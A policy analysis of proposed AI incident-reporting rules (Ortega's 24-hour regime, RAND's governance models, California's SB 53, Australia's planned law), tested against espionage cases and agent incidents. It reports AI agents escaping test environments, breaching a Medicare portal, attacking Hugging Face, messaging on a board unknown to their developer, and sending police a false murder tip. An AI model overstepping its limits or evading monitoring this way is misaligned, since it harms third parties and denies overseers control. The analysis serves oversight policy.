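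Immunity might bring forward people whom a spy has used. An engineer who accepted a consulting fee, answered a few technical questions and later began to wonder who the client was may be the only witness to a foreign operation, but could lose a job or face charges for speaking up. A rule that protects people who report such a contact within ten days, provided they did not know whom they were helping, would give that engineer a reason to tell someone before the client asks for more. Immunity would not make a spy confess, and aviation's version excludes crimes. NASA passes reports of criminal acts to the authorities with the names attached.

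## Proposed reporting rules for AI, tested on known incidents

Danish air traffic controllers reported far more of their errors after the law required them to report and protected those who did. Several groups now propose a similar duty for AI developers, some with similar protection. The proposals define "incident" differently, and those written for runaway AI agents do little about spies.

### A 24-hour rule for released models

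*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that American developers report threats to national security within 24 hours. Ortega wrote it at Apollo Research, which later helped write the memorandum on AI models as insiders.

The regime has three phases. In the first, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of harms such as a large cyberattack. Any later event that weakens a claim in the document would count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice attack an electricity substation, and then found a user getting that help, it would have to report this even if the power supply was not disrupted.

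In the second phase, the developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, through a phone line or mailbox monitored day and night. A short form covers what happened, the effects and what the company has done so far. The agency then coordinates any emergency response. In the third phase, the agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the company's documents, and can order all relevant developers to fix the same weakness.

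Ortega took most of this from existing rules for dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on how severe the incident is, and they must also report near misses. In 2024 one operator reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

The main gap is that the regime covers only publicly available models. OpenAI was testing unreleased models when its agents entered the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. A developer would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since each one creates something to report. Ortega therefore suggests that the agency review the document before release. The paper does not specify how strong the evidence against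 a claim has to be, or how hard a developer must look for incidents.

### Sharing centres and security standards

*AI Security Priorities* reports what more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research thought the field should do first. They ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. The agenda recommends a dedicated centre that would collect incidents and near misses from developers and their large customers, remove sensitive details and send out warnings. It recommends putting speed ahead of completeness and suggests legal protection for good-faith reports. Some contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, which is a reason to be cautious about the agenda's advice on audits, but less so about the sharing centre.

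*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a rival design in which the FBI, the National Security Agency, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would be members alongside developers and cloud companies. It also proposes that the Department of Homeland Security create an explicit safe harbour for sharing information about attacks on models, such as poisoned training data, which existing antitrust protections may not cover. With the FBI as a member, companies would be less likely to report to the wrong agency, but some might disclose less in its presence.

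Either kind of centre helps only if companies share information with it. OpenAI's leaders kept the 2023 break-in from the FBI because they saw no threat to national security, and they could have kept it from a voluntary centre for the same reason.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, compared four ways for the United States to improve developers' security. They drew on interviews and on seven sets of American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

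| RAND's model | Who takes part | Reporting and checks | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models | Incident reports, quarterly risk reports, inspections, government break-in tests, whistleblower protection | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, outside audits | Medium | Medium |
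| Industry-led certification | Developers that join | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, outside audits | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Anyone willing | Voluntary sharing of intelligence, help with vetting staff and testing defences | Low | Very light |

RAND does not recommend one model over the others. Mitch and colleagues think the strict model may be warranted for someone who believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and one of the lighter models for someone who doubts it. The ratings are their judgments, since nobody has tried any of the four models on AI developers. For insider cases, the first model has an advantage over most other proposals because it is meant to prevent theft as well as misuse.

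### Repairing California's law

Another group of proposals builds on SB 53, California's existing law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want the state to make the law work and learn from it. They argue that acting too early could lock in bad rules but waiting could leave people exposed, so their Carnegie report focuses on choices California can make now, including how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They also expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, which SB 53 does not provide for.

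In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law does not provide for an emergency response. Officials who learn that a catastrophe is about to happen would need legal powers to act, which a reporting duty alone does not give them.

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. It was the first major developer to do so, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its private data. It also wants stronger protection against models that get round a developer's own controls. In a post that Engadget quoted, OpenAI presented state laws as a possible basis for a national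 standard, which would spare developers from complying with many different ones.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach at least nine days before the company published this request, and the company told Australia about it 20 days afterwards. The people who wrote the request may not have known about the breach. But it was a good example of the conduct they described, and OpenAI did not need an amendment to report it.

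The proposed wording would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. It probably would not cover the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, or the thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki, because anyone could edit the wiki and it held no secrets. The request, as published, is for a duty to monitor. OpenAI was already monitoring the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it let the tests continue after two alerts. To change the outcome in a case like that, the law would also have to specify what a company must do after an alert.

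### Australia's bill for 2027

The Australian government promised a law two months after learning of the Medicare breach. On 10 November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government has not published the review.

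Under the plan, a new regulator would enforce six duties on the most advanced developers operating in Australia. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly"
- publish a safety and security framework
- adapt as standards change

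The list comes from *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. The firm points out that the government has not yet defined an incident, a "frontier AI company" or "rapidly", or set the penalties. Ministers plan to introduce the bill in 2027.

In October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report says these experts should have "employee-like access". The committee also wants clear reporting deadlines and limits on how regulators may use the reports, as Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains.

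The plan has few open opponents so far. The opposition welcomed new safeguards but warned against stifling innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification was currently voluntary, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Nobody has set a deadline yet, and disagreements will probably start when the draft specifies the number of hours and the size of the fine.

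### Five incidents under present and proposed rules

The table applies current laws and those due to take effect later to five incidents, as if the laws had been in force at the time. It treats CISA's draft rule for critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) as final. The last column uses whichever proposal would require the most in each case, with Ortega's 24-hour deadline. For human insiders and outside hackers, that proposal is RAND's government-enforced model, assuming its incident reports would cover stolen secrets.

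| Incident | Would present law require a report? | By when, and to whom | What the strongest proposal would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Not under the AI laws or CIRCIA. **Uncertain:** yes under the espionage rule for defence contractors, if it bound OpenAI | "Promptly", to the FBI | RAND's model: a certain duty, due 1 October |
| Ding's theft from Google | Not under the state AI laws, because nobody was hurt. **Uncertain:** yes under CIRCIA, if the loss was serious enough, and under the espionage rule, if it bound Google | 1 January 2024, to CISA; "promptly", to the FBI | RAND's model: due 30 December 2023, or 9 December if the first suspicious upload counted |
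| Break-in at OpenAI, 2023 | Not under the state AI laws. **Uncertain:** yes under CIRCIA or the EU Code, if the breach was serious enough | 72 hours, to CISA; 5 days, to the EU's AI Office | RAND's model: OpenAI's leaders could no longer decide to tell nobody |
| Medicare breach, 2026 | Not under the state AI laws. **Uncertain:** probably not under EU rules, given the small harm and a model not meant for release | If EU rules applied, 17 August, to the AI Office | Australia's law: due 13 August, to Australia |
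| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Not in California, according to a state official. **Uncertain:** perhaps under EU rules, if testing that reaches real systems falls within them | If EU rules applied, 25 July, to the AI Office | OpenAI's amendment with a reporting duty added: due 21 July, the day OpenAI went public anyway |

None of the five incidents clearly required a report under present law. For the three that involved people, the duty to report depends on whether a rule written for power stations or defence contractors also covers an AI developer. A lawyer could reasonably advise a company to report none of the five, though a more cautious one could advise reporting most.

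How California's SB 53 applies to the Hugging Face incident is slightly open to argument, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not known about, but it is a matter of judgment whether that was deception and whether it raised the risk of mass casualties.

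Who receives a report matters as much as when it is due. If California had adopted OpenAI's amendment and added it to the existing list of reportable incidents, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach to the state's disaster agency by 27 August. That agency may forward reports within California and to the US federal government, but it isn't required to notify the Australian government. Services Australia might therefore still not have learned of the breach until 10 September, the date it actually did.

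### The days a deadline could save

The next table separates the days that a 24-hour deadline could have saved from delays before discovery or after the report arrived.

| Incident | Days a deadline could have saved | Delay it could not have touched |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI | 0 to 7 | About three weeks of recording before the security sweep |
| Ding's theft | At most 7, or at most 28 if discovery was on 8 December | 587 days before Google found the early uploads |
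| Break-in at OpenAI, 2023 | All of the silence towards the FBI | Any time before OpenAI noticed |
| Medicare breach | 28 | 54 days before discovery and 9 inside the Australian government |
| Hugging Face attack | None before publication | 55 days from the agents' first escape to OpenAI's recognition of it |

A reporting deadline would have made the most difference in the 2023 break-in, which would have had to be reported instead of kept quiet. It would have cut the 92-day delay in the Medicare case by 28 days, and the year-and-a-half delay in the Ding case by a week or a month.

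Changing what triggers a report would have helped more in the Hugging Face attack than shortening the deadline. If the first alert on 27 June had counted as discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 28 June, ten days before the main attack began. An official who asked why the tests were still running might have prevented it. But a large developer's systems probably raise many false alarms, and reporting every alert would overwhelm officials. A narrower rule could give developers a day to have a person examine any alert about a model reaching the open internet, and require them to pause the test in the meantime. According to Xinhua, Jason Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now has monitoring that lets staff stop training in such cases.

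The nine-day delay inside the Australian government, caused by an unread email, checks at Services Australia and routine briefings, needs a different remedy. The rapid review recommends clearer rules on when agencies must report and escalate incidents, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Ortega's round-the-clock phone line would keep reports from sitting in an unread inbox, but someone would still have to understand the call. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to investigate serious AI incidents, which the plan does not yet specify.

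### Spies who read the reports

A government office that holds every developer's incident reports has a record of their weaknesses. A foreign intelligence service that gained access to the reports could learn which company had failed to notice an intruder and for how long, or that the FBI was watching one of the service's agents. *AI Security Priorities* recommends treating any sharing system as a high-value asset, with strict limits on who may see what.

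The danger depends on how much a report contains and how many people read it. A thief would gain little from a first report that a recorder was found in a conference room, but could exploit a full analysis of how an agent escaped its test environment until every developer had fixed the flaw. Officials could receive the short report immediately and read the technical analysis at the company's offices, much as METR's researchers read OpenAI's transcripts. That would be slow for a sharing centre with a dozen members, who all need the details to protect themselves. The objection is therefore stronger against sharing centres than against a confidential call to one agency.

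Secrecy also has a drawback. If a spy is already inside the company, the foreign intelligence service knows about the weakness, and secrecy only hides it from the government and the other developers.

### Spoiled investigations

A report can also reach someone who acts on it too soon, as MI5 found in 1938 when the FBI's early arrest of a German spy spoiled a wider round-up. A rule that sent the name of an engineer under suspicion to a state disaster agency, a federal regulator and three foreign governments on the same day would create a similar risk.

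The cases against Alfozan and Ding suggest that a confidential report to the right agency does not have this effect. OpenAI and Google both reported to the FBI while the suspect was free, and neither suspect seems to have found out. For suspected espionage, a rule could have developers report only to the FBI at first and let the FBI wait for a fixed period before telling others, as the Attorney General can already delay a listed company's public filing. An open-ended delay would be a mistake, because another developer may be employing the suspect's friend.

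Sending reports only to civilian regulators can instead leave the police without a formal report. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It also saw no need for further action at that stage, so a formal report might have changed nothing. But a government that wants the police to consider such cases has to make sure somebody tells them.

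### Lawyers and criminal penalties

Mandatory reports may arrive just before the deadline and contain only the legal minimum, because company lawyers will review them first and a careful lawyer removes whatever could help a prosecutor or a plaintiff. No study has measured this effect at AI developers. OpenAI's legal team helped with the email to Services Australia, which came four weeks after the break-in was discovered and described it as a vulnerability, but that doesn't show that the lawyers caused the delay or the wording.

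Australia is considering a remedy called limited use. The parliamentary committee's final report recommends barring regulators from basing penalties on what a company was required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate for themselves and penalise what they found. For example, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the company could describe the break-in frankly on the first day, and the regulator could still fine the company using logs obtained from the hospital.

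But the government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Under the version Information Age describes, a company would be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. A first report of a serious incident would then often be evidence of the harmful conduct. Unless limited use also binds criminal prosecutors, a lawyer would have good reason to leave out of the report anything about what the company knew beforehand, which is what investigators most need. The offence and the limited-use protection can coexist if the protection covers prosecutions and companies lose it when they report late or lie. The government has accepted a recommendation to explore such protections, but has not said how they would work.

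Even generous protection would stop at the border. An Australian promise would not prevent an American customer from suing over the same facts.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Leading AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's best AI talent comes from China. Some officials in the Trump administration have called employing Chinese nationals a security vulnerability, according to Mint. Given this suspicion, a duty to report "possible" espionage could lead a nervous manager to report an engineer for phoning relatives in Shanghai.

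Screening for spies could produce reports mostly about innocent people. Suppose that 2,000 employees of a company have close family abroad and two of them are spies. A screening rule that flags both spies and 5 per cent of the others would produce about 102 reports, 100 of them on innocent people. Each of those people might lose access to their work, or a visa, without being told why.

The usual argument for considering foreign ties is that foreign services put pressure on people with relatives under their control. *AI Security Priorities* recommends vetting staff with sensitive access for foreign contacts, as well as for debts, criminal history and other signs of vulnerability. But vetting people before granting them access is different from a duty to report a suspect. The known cases began with conduct, when OpenAI found a recorder and Google noticed uploads to a private account. A reporting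 rule could use the same kind of trigger, such as copied files, hidden devices or undisclosed payments, and state that nationality or family ties alone never qualify. This would be fairer and would also improve security, because employees with family abroad are among the most likely to be approached by a foreign service, and they won't report the approach if they expect to become suspects.

OpenAI warns its staff about such approaches. In one training story, a spy befriends an employee at a playground. These warnings are useful only if employees who are approached feel safe telling someone.

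### Whistleblowers reported as threats

Under CISA's definition, an insider threat need not involve a foreign state. An employee who gives a confidential safety document to an outside evaluator has used their authorized access in a way the company may consider harmful. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, which they deny. If the law had required OpenAI to report insider incidents, it could have reported the three to a government agency as a security risk, and might have felt obliged to.

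RAND's strictest model combines incident reports with protection for whistleblowers, and any rule on human insiders probably needs both. Such a rule could exclude disclosures to a regulator or to an evaluator whom the company has given access, and require the company to report whether the accused person had raised a safety concern. A company could still falsely accuse a whistleblower, but an official would know to ask for the accused person's account.

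The Australian committee's embedded experts could also avoid this problem, because they could report an incident without asking management or risking their careers at the company. But they would be outsiders with an employee's access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. A foreign intelligence service might find an evaluator on a public salary easier to recruit than an engineer with stock options, so the experts would need at least as much vetting as the staff they monitor.

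### No duty on governments to warn

All of these proposals put the binding duties on companies. Under Ortega's regime, the agency can order other developers to fix a weakness, but they would hear about it only after an investigation into its cause. The sharing centres would allow governments to pass on threat intelligence but not require them to. RAND puts intelligence-sharing in its voluntary model. Australia's six duties all fall on developers, and the known recommendations for its own agencies are about looking after their systems and telling one another about incidents.

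This is a serious omission because companies cannot collect the missing information themselves, for example by running an informant in a foreign ministry. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that a developer would need at least five years and active help from national security agencies to withstand the best-funded state attackers.

An agency can have a duty to warn without being forced to expose its source. The American directive on threats to life could be extended to specific plots to steal model weights or training code. An agency that learned of such a plot would have, say, three days to either warn the developer or have a senior official record why it did not. An inspector with the right clearances could review the refusals each year and publish their number. Agencies would object that this creates paperwork about their most sensitive sources, but they could keep those records where they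 keep the sources' reports.

Warning an ally about a company's incident should be easier, since the information usually comes from the company, not a spy. Companies could state on the reporting form which countries the incident affects and whether the agency may tell their governments. With consent already given, an American agency that heard about the Medicare breach on 13 August could have told Australia on 14 August, nearly four weeks before OpenAI did. Companies should also state whether they have told the victim directly, which would often be even faster.

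Of the five incidents, only the Hugging Face attack even partly tests a duty to warn companies. Hugging Face reported the intruder to the FBI before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. If the FBI had been obliged to send the intruder's technical traces to every large developer, OpenAI might have recognised its own machines a few days sooner. Nobody has said publicly whether the FBI shared the traces.
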